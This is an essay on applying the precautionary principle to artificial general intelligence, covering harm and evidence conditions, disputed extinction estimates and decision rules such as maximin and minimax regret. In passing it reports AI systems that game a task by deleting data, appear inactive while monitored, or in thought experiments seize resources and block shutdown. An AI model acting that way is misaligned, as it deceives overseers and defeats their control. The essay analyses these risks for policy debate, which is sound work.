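# The Precautionary Principle and Artificial General Intelligence: Worst-Case Rules, the Burden of Proof and the Objections

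## What the precautionary principle says and what choice about AI it is applied to

The precautionary principle is a family of principles under which a serious threat can justify protective measures before it is scientifically certain. Lawmakers first used it against air and sea pollution, and its use has since spread to chemicals, food and genetically modified crops. The encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle* (Munthe, 2020) counts artificial intelligence among the technologies to which ethicists now apply it. The hardest case within AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Many experts think AGI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, though many others doubt it. Whether such a threat justifies restricting the technology now, and how severely, depends a good deal on which version of the principle is applied.

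The usual argument for a precautionary principle is historical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos: regulators disregarded the chance of harm until there was proof that it caused lung disease, and by then it was too late to prevent severe damage. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which collects such cases, records clear warnings about asbestos from 1898 onwards. Nobody responded by systematically monitoring workers' health, although the techniques for doing so existed. Because the warnings in these cases turned out to be right, the cases are good evidence of the harm that waiting can do but poor evidence of how often early warnings are mistaken.

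### From German clean-air law to the European Commission

The name "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*; *Vorsorge* means care or provision ahead of time. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds the idea in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s and dates its first appearance in English-language documents to 1982. According to *Precautionary principle*, a page by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, German authorities already had a duty under older law to prevent dangers, meaning damage they could foresee with reasonable probability. The precautionary principle also allows the state to act earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk, without first being convinced that the risk is real.

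Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, date the principle's first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to guide the regulation of pollutants. The wording that most people now quote is from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures".

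The Rio wording is a modest commitment because it rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for not acting. A government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the damage would be slight. Turner and Hartzell add that someone who takes no precautions complies fully with the wording as long as they never give scientific uncertainty as the reason.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle than Rio's. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text. It covers "threats of harm to human health or the environment", however minor, while Rio requires a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". It says precautionary measures "should be taken",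 which goes further than Rio's rule against using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It also drops Rio's condition that measures be cost-effective. Finally, it places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", which the Network took to mean that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

Philosophers use this difference to sort versions of the principle into weak and strong. Under a weak version, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, while under a strong version, people must stop or restrict the activity until someone shows it to be safe. Rio is the standard example of a weak version. Wingspread is often given as an example of a strong one, though it fits only loosely because its central sentence does not specify which measures to take or who must take them. "Safe" need not mean free of all risk. In Munthe's formulation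 of the strong idea, we have reason to prevent an activity unless someone has shown that it does not impose "too serious risks", and what counts as too serious is left to ethical argument.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position somewhere between the two. Regulators begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. If it cannot determine the risk with enough certainty but does give "reasonable grounds for concern", they may act. Their measures must be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen and consistent with those taken in similar cases. Regulators must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and revise the measures as evidence comes in.

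In its Communication, the European Commission allowed for responses other than bans, although critics often describe the precautionary principle as a way of producing them. The Commission rejected zero risk as a target. It counted funding a research programme or informing the public of a possible hazard as precautionary responses, and it accepted that the right decision may be to do nothing. It also held that in some cases a total ban is "the sole possible response". The Commission noted that European law already puts the burden of proof on the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, but it declined to turn this into a general rule.

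### Three parts that can vary separately

In an analysis that Turner and Hartzell build on, the philosopher Neil Manson proposed in 2002 that every precautionary principle, however it is worded, has three parts. The harm condition (Manson's "damage condition") specifies how bad the possible effect must be. The evidence condition (his "knowledge condition") specifies how well supported the link between the activity and the effect must be. The remedy is what people must do once both conditions hold.

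Changing any one part produces a different principle. Under one version, a developer must obtain a licence before training an AI system if there are credible scientific grounds for thinking the system could cause human extinction. Weakening the evidence condition to mere possibility gives something close to what Manson calls the "catastrophe principle", which applies to the very many activities whose disastrous outcomes nobody can rule out. If the evidence condition stays at credible grounds but the harm condition is lowered to any injury to anyone's health, the licence requirement covers an ordinary chatbot that might give somebody bad medical advice. A fourth version keeps both original conditions but replaces the licence with a ban. A person can consistently accept one of these principles and reject the other three, so nobody can assess the claim that "the precautionary principle applies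 to AGI" until the harm, the evidence required and the remedy are specified.

People most often leave the principle's remedy vague. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four things that "precautionary measure" might mean: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and arranging in advance to repair the damage. For AGI, these might be not building the system, testing it before release, limiting the computers and accounts it can reach, and setting up a compensation fund. The fund makes sense for many of the harms that AI can do, but it would be useless against extinction because nobody would be left to claim on it.

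Turner and Hartzell revise the Wingspread wording of the precautionary principle several times and conclude that making it more precise makes it less plausible each time. But their worked examples all start from that wording, which is among the vaguest. In reply to the general form of this objection, Munthe argues that closer analysis yields many versions that are more precise, some of which can withstand much of the common criticism.

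Versions of the principle also differ in purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that guide action from principles about what to believe and principles of procedure. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, could guide action. A rule that gives extra weight to evidence of danger concerns belief, and a rule that assigns the burden of proof concerns procedure. Someone might want to place a heavy burden of proof on AI developers but reject maximin.

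### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of scientific certainty" covers several different states of knowledge, and which one people are in affects which rules they can use.

A decision involves risk, in the technical sense, when people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. In roulette, for example, the casino cannot predict where the ball will land, but it can calculate what it will earn over a year.

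Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no adequate basis for assigning them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this condition from risk in 1921. The debate over genetically modified organisms in the early 2000s, as Turner and Hartzell describe it, is a fair example. People could name the feared harms quite precisely, such as insect-resistant maize harming monarch butterflies or engineered salmon escaping from fish farms, but they found it difficult to estimate how likely or how severe those harms were.

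Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are unknown. The European Environment Agency gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They were relatively inert under normal conditions and, by the usual measures, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. Before scientists proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion in 1974, nobody had thought of an ozone hole, so nobody had given it even a low probability. The agency thinks regulators could still have done better, because they knew that the chemicals were artificial and new, persisted in the environment and would spread everywhere, so any problem would take many years to go away.

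The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A regulator may know only that the chance of some disaster lies between 1 and 10 per cent, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such partial or imprecise probabilities as uncertainty. AGI probably falls mostly under uncertainty too. People can name the outcome they fear, but Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-education programme at the University of Texas, notes that the experts who fear it cannot quantify its likelihood with confidence. Some of them still offer numbers, though it is disputed whether these are good enough to calculate with. Some ignorance is presumably involved as well, as with any technology this new.

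### The outcome people fear and the options they have

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, whereas AGI only matches them. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example if people survived but could never regain control of their future from machines.

The link between them is a worry about goals. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Ethics Unwrapped cites, someone gives an AI system the task of making as many paper clips as possible. A weak system with that task would be a nuisance at worst. A superintelligent one might, without hating anyone, take over the materials and energy that people need to live and prevent anyone from switching it off, because both would let it make more paper clips. The thought experiment does not settle whether real systems would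 behave like this, which is a question about evidence.

The precautionary principle grew up around smoke and pesticides, but precautionary thinking also addressed human extinction before the Rio Declaration. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, who gave an early version of the principle in 1979, wanted people to give prophecies of doom "greater heed" than prophecies of bliss. Munthe reads Jonas's rule as forbidding people to risk the extermination of humanity, whatever the odds.

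What can governments actually choose between? Most proposals for AGI come down to one of four options:

- Continue. Developers build and release systems within the general law, and answer for any damage afterwards.
- Continue under licence. A developer may train or release a system above some level of capability only with a regulator's permission, and gets the permission by meeting stated safety requirements.
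- Pause until some condition holds. All the developers that the rule covers stop work above that level until, for instance, researchers can check reliably whether a system has the goals that its makers intended.
- Ban. Work towards AGI stops, and no stated condition would restart it. Lifting the ban would take a new political decision.

These options can overlap. A licence that no developer can obtain is a ban in practice, and so is a pause whose condition nobody can satisfy.

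The weak version of the principle does little to help choose among the four options. It rules out one argument for simply continuing, that nobody has proved AGI dangerous, but someone who wants to continue can still appeal to the technology's benefits or the drawbacks of restricting it. The strong version does exclude unrestricted development once its harm and evidence conditions are met. But it calls for restriction until someone shows the activity to be safe, which fits a licence or a pause better than a permanent ban, because a permanent ban would stay in place even if a developer had excellent evidence of safety.

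There are two main objections to applying the principle here. One is that it would block beneficial technology, because regulators who focus on a new system's dangers overlook what people lose by going without it. The other is that it gives no definite answer under uncertainty. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, calls the principle "hopelessly vague".

The strength of the objection about lost benefits depends on the remedy. Ethics Unwrapped gives faster vaccine development and the prediction of protein structures as examples of those benefits. A ban on all AI research would have prevented both, but a ban confined to AGI might not have, since a specialised system predicted the protein structures. Under a licence, people lose only the systems that fail to meet the requirements, plus the time and money spent on testing. Those losses could still be large if the requirements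 are badly drafted. But even if critics show that a ban would do more harm than good, they still need a separate argument against licensing.

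## How grave the harm and how strong the evidence must be

The precautionary principle applies to AGI only if the feared harm is grave enough and the evidence for it is strong enough. Human extinction meets every harm condition described above, so most of the argument is about evidence. But people fear several harms from AGI, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

### Catastrophic, irreversible and existential harm

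A harm is catastrophic because of its size. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, uses the word only for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, whatever its size. The loss of one species of beetle, for example, is irreversible but not catastrophic. An existential catastrophe is both, and it removes the means of recovery. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be catastrophic, but the survivors could rebuild and regulate laboratories better afterwards. Nobody could do that after extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines.

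A regulator convinced that AGI could not wipe out humanity can end its inquiry if its harm condition covers only existential harm. If the condition covers catastrophic harm, the regulator must still ask whether a system could help terrorists design a pathogen that would kill millions. Phillips-Robins treats the two kinds of risk together, arguing that policies against catastrophe generally guard against extinction as well. That seems right for laboratory security. It is less clear for AGI, because halting work on more capable systems goes well beyond what is needed to prevent ordinary misuse.

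### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

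Most writing about AI and extinction concerns decisive risk, and the usual case for it rests on two theses that Bostrom set out. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises the paper-clip example, holding that very different goals call for similar means. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a much stronger claim. It argues that AI will not stop at human level and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones. It concludes that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

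Kasirzadeh explains accumulative risk through systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads from one institution to others and grows as each failure overloads the next. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, mass surveillance has changed how people behave, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but they make one another worse.

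Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, supported mainly by analogies with market crashes and cascading power failures. These are good evidence that gradual weakening can end in sudden collapse, but weaker evidence that nobody could recover from it, since economies recover from crashes and engineers restore power. The scenario also includes engineered pathogens, which might make recovery impossible, but the pathogens would then account for most of the existential danger.

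Accumulative risk also makes it hard to say when the principle applies. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that a regulator who assesses one AI product will find real benefits and very little risk of collapse, but may find enough risk to justify precaution when assessing all such products together. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess products individually or together. Vredenburgh adds that decisive risk can accumulate in the same way, if each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the total chance of extinction.

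### Why bare possibility is too low a bar

By comparing the catastrophe principle to Pascal's wager, Manson showed why the mere possibility of a catastrophe cannot satisfy the evidence condition. If it could, the debate over AGI would already be settled, because nobody can rule out that AGI will kill everyone.

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness or suffering outweighs anything finite they might lose by believing. The standard reply is that there might be other gods, including one who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe as insurance. Pascal's reasoning would then support unbelief just as well. Turner and Hartzell report Manson's parallel argument that it is always possible for a precaution itself to lead to catastrophe. A ban on AGI might prevent the discovery of a drug that would have stopped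 a lethal pandemic, or push AGI research into secret military laboratories. Someone who goes by possibility alone has as much reason to fear the ban as the technology, and could also object to having children, since any child might grow up to start a nuclear war.

Manson's argument defeats only those versions of the principle that apply whenever harm is merely possible. The usual fix is to require a credible threat. The philosopher David Resnik, whose version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, asks for precautions against threats that are "plausible and serious". A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, which might appeal to precedent, analogy or explanatory power. Resnik allows that people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost certain not to happen. Turner and Hartzell warn that if regulators demand too much evidence before they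 count something as a threat, the principle no longer applies in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

The philosopher Huw Price argues that the evidence required depends on the size of the harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) says that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse error.

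The graver the harm, the lower the probability needed to justify a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. On average, it is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Say that a safety test costs as much as society would normally spend to save ten lives. If the failure it prevents would kill 1,000 people, the test is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 100. If the failure would kill eight billion, the chance need only exceed 1 in 800 million. As the loss grows without limit, the required probability approaches zero, and the argument becomes Pascal's wager. Resnik's plausibility requirement prevents this, because people must have some reason to believe in the threat before they consider its size.

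Price's evidence that the risk is more than a bare possibility is that many leading AI scientists, including Stuart Russell, are worried about it. He was objecting to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed their concerns as "fearmongering narratives", and he concedes that some major figures disagree with them. His rule is about when to take a risk seriously, which may require only that somebody investigate it. A ban has a much higher *C* than an investigation, so it needs a higher *p*.

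### Whether the extinction estimates are worth anything

Calculations like these need a value for *p*, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has one fit for the purpose. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the premise that a state that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the figures it relies on. They then go through the ways a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic, and reject each of them.

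An estimate of probability might rest on past cases, as when insurers predict a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

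An estimate might instead come from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but they can estimate how often such strikes happen by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement, and those estimates vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor take their figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among "superforecasters", trained forecasters with strong records, the median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of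 the answers were 1 per cent or lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records could not show whom to trust, because forecasting scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If this floor is called ε and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only a fraction ε of all events. On those events it worsens the forecaster's expected logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, by an amount of order ε, which comes to order ε² when averaged over all events. Luck makes the average of *N* scores vary by an amount proportional to 1/√*N*, so the difference becomes detectable only when *N* is about 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million forecasts when ε is 0.01.

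That number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores in much the same way. If every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand questions would reveal the exaggeration. So rarity alone does not make this kind of skill impossible to measure. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem, since someone who forecasts dam failures well may have no special insight into superintelligence.

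Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons the estimates might be too low, but set them aside because they think people who propose restrictions should have to justify their figures. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

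Matthew Tokson, a law professor, replied within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024). He first denies that regulators need a reliable number for the risk, because they have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

His second argument is that extinction by AI is less unprecedented than it sounds, because people can break it into parts that do have precedents:

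- Someone builds AI that exceeds human abilities in general. Computers already do so in chess and Go, and past breakthroughs in AI give some guide to future ones.
- The system's aims conflict with human interests. Tokson mentions a system that its makers trained to sort data quickly, which found that the quickest way was to delete the data, and another that learned to appear inactive when researchers were monitoring it.
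- The conflict ends in human extinction. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and since humans came to dominate the planet other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

Tokson says that one then only needs to multiply the probabilities, which is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But if the probabilities are rough guesses, the result will be rough too. Suppose reasonable people put the first step between 50 and 90 per cent, the second between 10 and 50, and the third between 1 and 50. Their estimates of the probability of extinction could then range from 0.05 per cent to over 22 per cent, about as wide a spread as the tournament's. The precedents also get weaker with each step. Rats have exterminated ground-nesting birds on islands, but this is weak evidence of what software would do to people who can see the threat coming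 and control its electricity supply.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk cannot be reliably estimated. An official who entered 3 per cent into a cost–benefit analysis of AGI would give the result false precision. But this alone does not show that governments should not restrict AI. A reader who commented on their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk", as the essay also claims. A precautionary principle is also meant for cases in which there are no reliable probabilities, and it could never apply to those cases if its evidence condition required one.

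Tokson's precedents meet a moderate evidence condition because they give reasons, from analogy and observed behaviour, to think that each step could happen. They show that the threat is more than a bare possibility, but not that it is likely, and they do not by themselves justify any particular remedy.

Phillips-Robins would reject both sides' assumption that officials can sensibly proceed without a probability. People who say that nobody could put a number on the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the subway, so they must think the chance is small. Similarly, a regulator who permits a system is treating the risk as low enough, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. Phillips-Robins therefore prefers cost–benefit analysis, with a written justification alongside the numbers, to the precautionary principle. Phillips-Robins is right that regulators cannot avoid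 taking a position on how large the risk is, but the figure their decision implies may still be a guess, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

### What the surveys of experts measured

Tokson relies heavily on the opinion of AI researchers, and surveys of that opinion seem to differ widely. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent one in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take part, and they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the number invited. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent).

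The survey usually cited on the other side is AI Impacts' earlier *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 2,778 respondents. It asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half the respondents said 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tokson gives a higher figure, with a majority at 10 per cent or more.

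The two surveys are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about "alignment and control", which made up another 4 per cent, separately from existential risk, although losing control of AI is the main way people expect an existential catastrophe to happen. The low figure for existential risk is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it gives little reason to think they consider extinction implausible.

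Both surveys may also have unrepresentative samples. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Others who shared his view may have declined too, which would push the average estimate up. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the organisation's methods, citing a response rate of 15 per cent and efforts to limit this kind of bias. It criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for a response rate of only 4 per cent and for not reporting similar efforts. Still, about 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not answer.

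The wording of a question can affect the answers more than the choice of sample does. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when respondents answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of "1 in X". People who can give both answers probably do not have a settled probability in mind.

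The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in which the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, first from any source and then "directly caused by AI". The second question fits decisive risk well but accumulative risk badly, because if AI had weakened a society for years before a war or a pandemic destroyed it, forecasters might not agree that AI was the direct cause.

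### Evidence from current systems

Tests of the models of 2025 and 2026 bear more directly on the evidence condition than surveys do, because surveys are a substitute for evidence about the systems themselves. The number of deaths that AI has caused so far is of little use. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in such deaths would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from current AI, whereas people fear later systems. Evidence is more useful if it bears on one of Tokson's three steps and shows how things change as systems become more capable.

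For the first step, the tests measure how long and how varied a task a system can finish without help. One of them, METR's time-horizon benchmark, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. People can check forecasts of such results within a year or two, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of forecasting. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the same forecasters thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their success with the benchmarks is a reason to take their expectations about capabilities seriously, but it does not support their estimates of catastrophe, which depend on the other two steps.

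The second step depends on whether systems deceive their testers or resist shutdown without being told to. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour can show that it is possible, but only observation of ordinary use can show how common it is. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a system that can recognise a test might behave well only while people are watching.

The third step depends on what a misbehaving system could do. Researchers can test whether monitoring catches it, whether it can get past limits on its access to computers and money, and how much it would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The results could weaken or strengthen the case for precaution. If dangerous behaviour became rarer as systems became more capable, and monitors caught nearly all of what remained, decisive risk would be less plausible than it is now.

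Accumulative risk needs another kind of evidence, because every system might pass its own tests while society became more fragile. Vredenburgh suggests a model from banking, the stress tests that central banks have run since the financial crisis to find out whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. Vredenburgh says that researchers still need to develop an equivalent for the combined effect of AI on power grids, labour markets and public trust.

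## Maximin and the other rules for choosing without probabilities

A government might find the threat from AGI credible but agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can say how likely it is. It would still have to decide what to do, and better forecasts may not arrive in time to help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, does not even give a definitive timeline to AGI, because "such precision would be misleading".

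The usual advice for choosing without probabilities is to consider the worst case. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) describes a tradition in decision theory that follows the maxim "Live to fight another day". It includes maximin, gamma-maximin, minimax regret and, in certain settings, the Hurwicz rule. These rules can recommend different choices in the same situation.

The payoffs in this table are invented for illustration. Extinction scores 0 and the best possible future scores 100.

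| | AGI is controllable by default | AGI is controllable only after more years of safety work | AGI is never controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay, then build | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Never build | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If AGI is controllable by default, delay lowers the score by 10 points because people go without its benefits for some years. If control takes more safety work, building now causes extinction and delay prevents it. If AGI is never controllable, building it causes extinction whether people do it now or later. Never building scores 30 in every column, because AGI's controllability doesn't matter if nobody builds it. "Delay" here means building at the end of the wait, whatever the safety work has found. A delay that could turn into a ban would score better in the last column, because people could still decide not to build.

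Decision theorists agree on one principle for such tables, which is to reject any dominated option. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This principle eliminates nothing here, because each option is the best one in some column, so the government needs another rule. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that decision theory does not rank any of the main candidate rules as more intelligent than the others.

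### Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule

Maximin selects the row whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs are 0 for building now, 0 for delay and 30 for never building, so it selects never building.

Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, without probabilities or numerical values, so the size of the gains makes no difference. Never building would still be the maximin choice if it scored 1 instead of 30, because 1 is better than extinction. Maximin's defenders usually restrict it to special conditions, one of which is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

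Maximax, the optimist's counterpart to maximin, selects the row with the highest best payoff. The best payoffs are 100, 90 and 30, so maximax selects building now, even though that leads to extinction in two of the three columns.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise. Give the worst payoff in each row a weight α between 0 and 1, give the best payoff the remaining weight, 1 − α, and choose the row with the highest total:

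- Build now scores 100 × (1 − α) + 0 × α, which is 100(1 − α).
- Delay scores 90(1 − α).
- Never build scores 30 whatever α is.

Building now wins when 100(1 − α) is greater than 30, which means when α is below 0.7. Above 0.7, never building wins. Two officials with α values of 0.69 and 0.71 would therefore recommend opposite extremes.

The Hurwicz rule does not select delay at any value of α. Delay has the same worst payoff as building now and a lower best payoff. The rule uses only those two payoffs, so it leaves out the 80 points that delay earns if control takes more work. Yet that possibility is the main reason anyone proposes a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for "conservative limits on AI development" on the ground that nobody knows where the catastrophic thresholds lie. It also asks world leaders to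 weigh the likelihood and consequences of the risks and benefits for pauses of different lengths, which neither maximin nor the Hurwicz rule requires.

### Minimax regret

Abraham Wald set out maximin in a 1950 book. In a 1951 review of the book, the statistician Leonard Savage objected that looking only at the worst states was pessimistic, and he suggested minimax regret instead. An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. In the example, the best available payoffs are 100, 80 and 30, and subtracting each row from them gives the regrets.

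| | Controllable by default | Controllable after more work | Never controllable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Delay, then build | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Never build | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

Delay has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret selects it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. Both guard against a bad result, but minimax regret also counts missed benefits as a loss.

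*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty under which governments would stop work that materially advances towards superintelligence. If they wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, they lose economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that did not sign or do not comply. Maximin gives the losses from wrongly halting no weight as long as they are less bad than extinction.

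TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends minimax regret for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. Nobody would be left to demand a justification after human extinction, so for AGI regret is better understood as a measure of lost value than as a feeling or a political risk.

Minimax regret is attractive in medicine because it lets a planner hedge between treatments. Suppose an established treatment cures 50 patients in every 100, while a new one cures somewhere between 40 and 90. Maximin selects the established treatment because the new one could cure only 40. But using only the established treatment could mean 40 fewer cures than the new one would have achieved, while using only the new treatment could mean at most 10 fewer than the established one. These shortfalls are the largest regrets. Manski shows that if the planner can divide the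 patients, minimax regret sets each treatment's share in proportion to the largest regret from using only the other. Here, 80 per cent of patients would get the new treatment and 20 per cent the old, which reduces the largest possible regret to 8 cures per 100. No government can hedge against extinction in this way, because an uncontrollable AGI built in one country would endanger people everywhere.

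Under minimax regret, adding an option that is not itself chosen can also change which of the other options is. Suppose the table gains a fourth option with payoffs of 20, 20 and 80. The best available payoff in the last column rises from 30 to 80, so the largest regret of delay rises to 80. Never building still has a largest regret of 70, so the rule now selects it instead of delay. It does not select the new option, whose largest regret is also 80. This breaks a condition that Stewart calls perhaps the most central of its kind, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when others are removed from the list. A defender can reply that what people give up by choosing one option depends on what else they could have had. That is reasonable, but it also means that lobbyists could change the recommendation by getting an option added or removed.

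### Equal probabilities and gamma-maximin

Someone who has no idea which of the three states is true might treat them as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average. Building now averages 33, delay 57 and never building 30, so they would choose delay.

The rule's recommendation depends on how people divide up the states. Suppose an engineer distinguishes four reasons why AGI might never be controllable and gives each its own column. There are now six states, four of them fatal to anyone who builds. The averages become 17 for building now, 28 for delay and 30 for never building, so the rule recommends a ban, even though nobody has learned anything about AGI and the engineer has only described one possibility in more detail.

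Gamma-maximin is for people who can narrow the probabilities down without settling on one figure. They collect all the probabilities they consider reasonable, work out each option's expected value under the least favourable of them, and choose the option for which this value is highest. In the example, let *p* be the probability that AGI is never controllable, and assume that the other two states are equally likely if it is not. Each then has probability (1 − *p*)/2, and the expected values are:

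- Build now: 100 × (1 − *p*)/2, or 50(1 − *p*).
- Delay: (90 + 80) × (1 − *p*)/2, or 85(1 − *p*).
- Never build: 30.

The least favourable *p* for both options that involve building is the highest one. Delay beats never building when 85(1 − *p*) is greater than 30, that is, when *p* is below about 65 per cent. If a regulator considers every figure from 1 to 50 per cent reasonable, delay scores 42.5, building now 25 and never building 30, so delay wins. If the reasonable figures go up to 80 per cent, delay scores 17 and never building wins.

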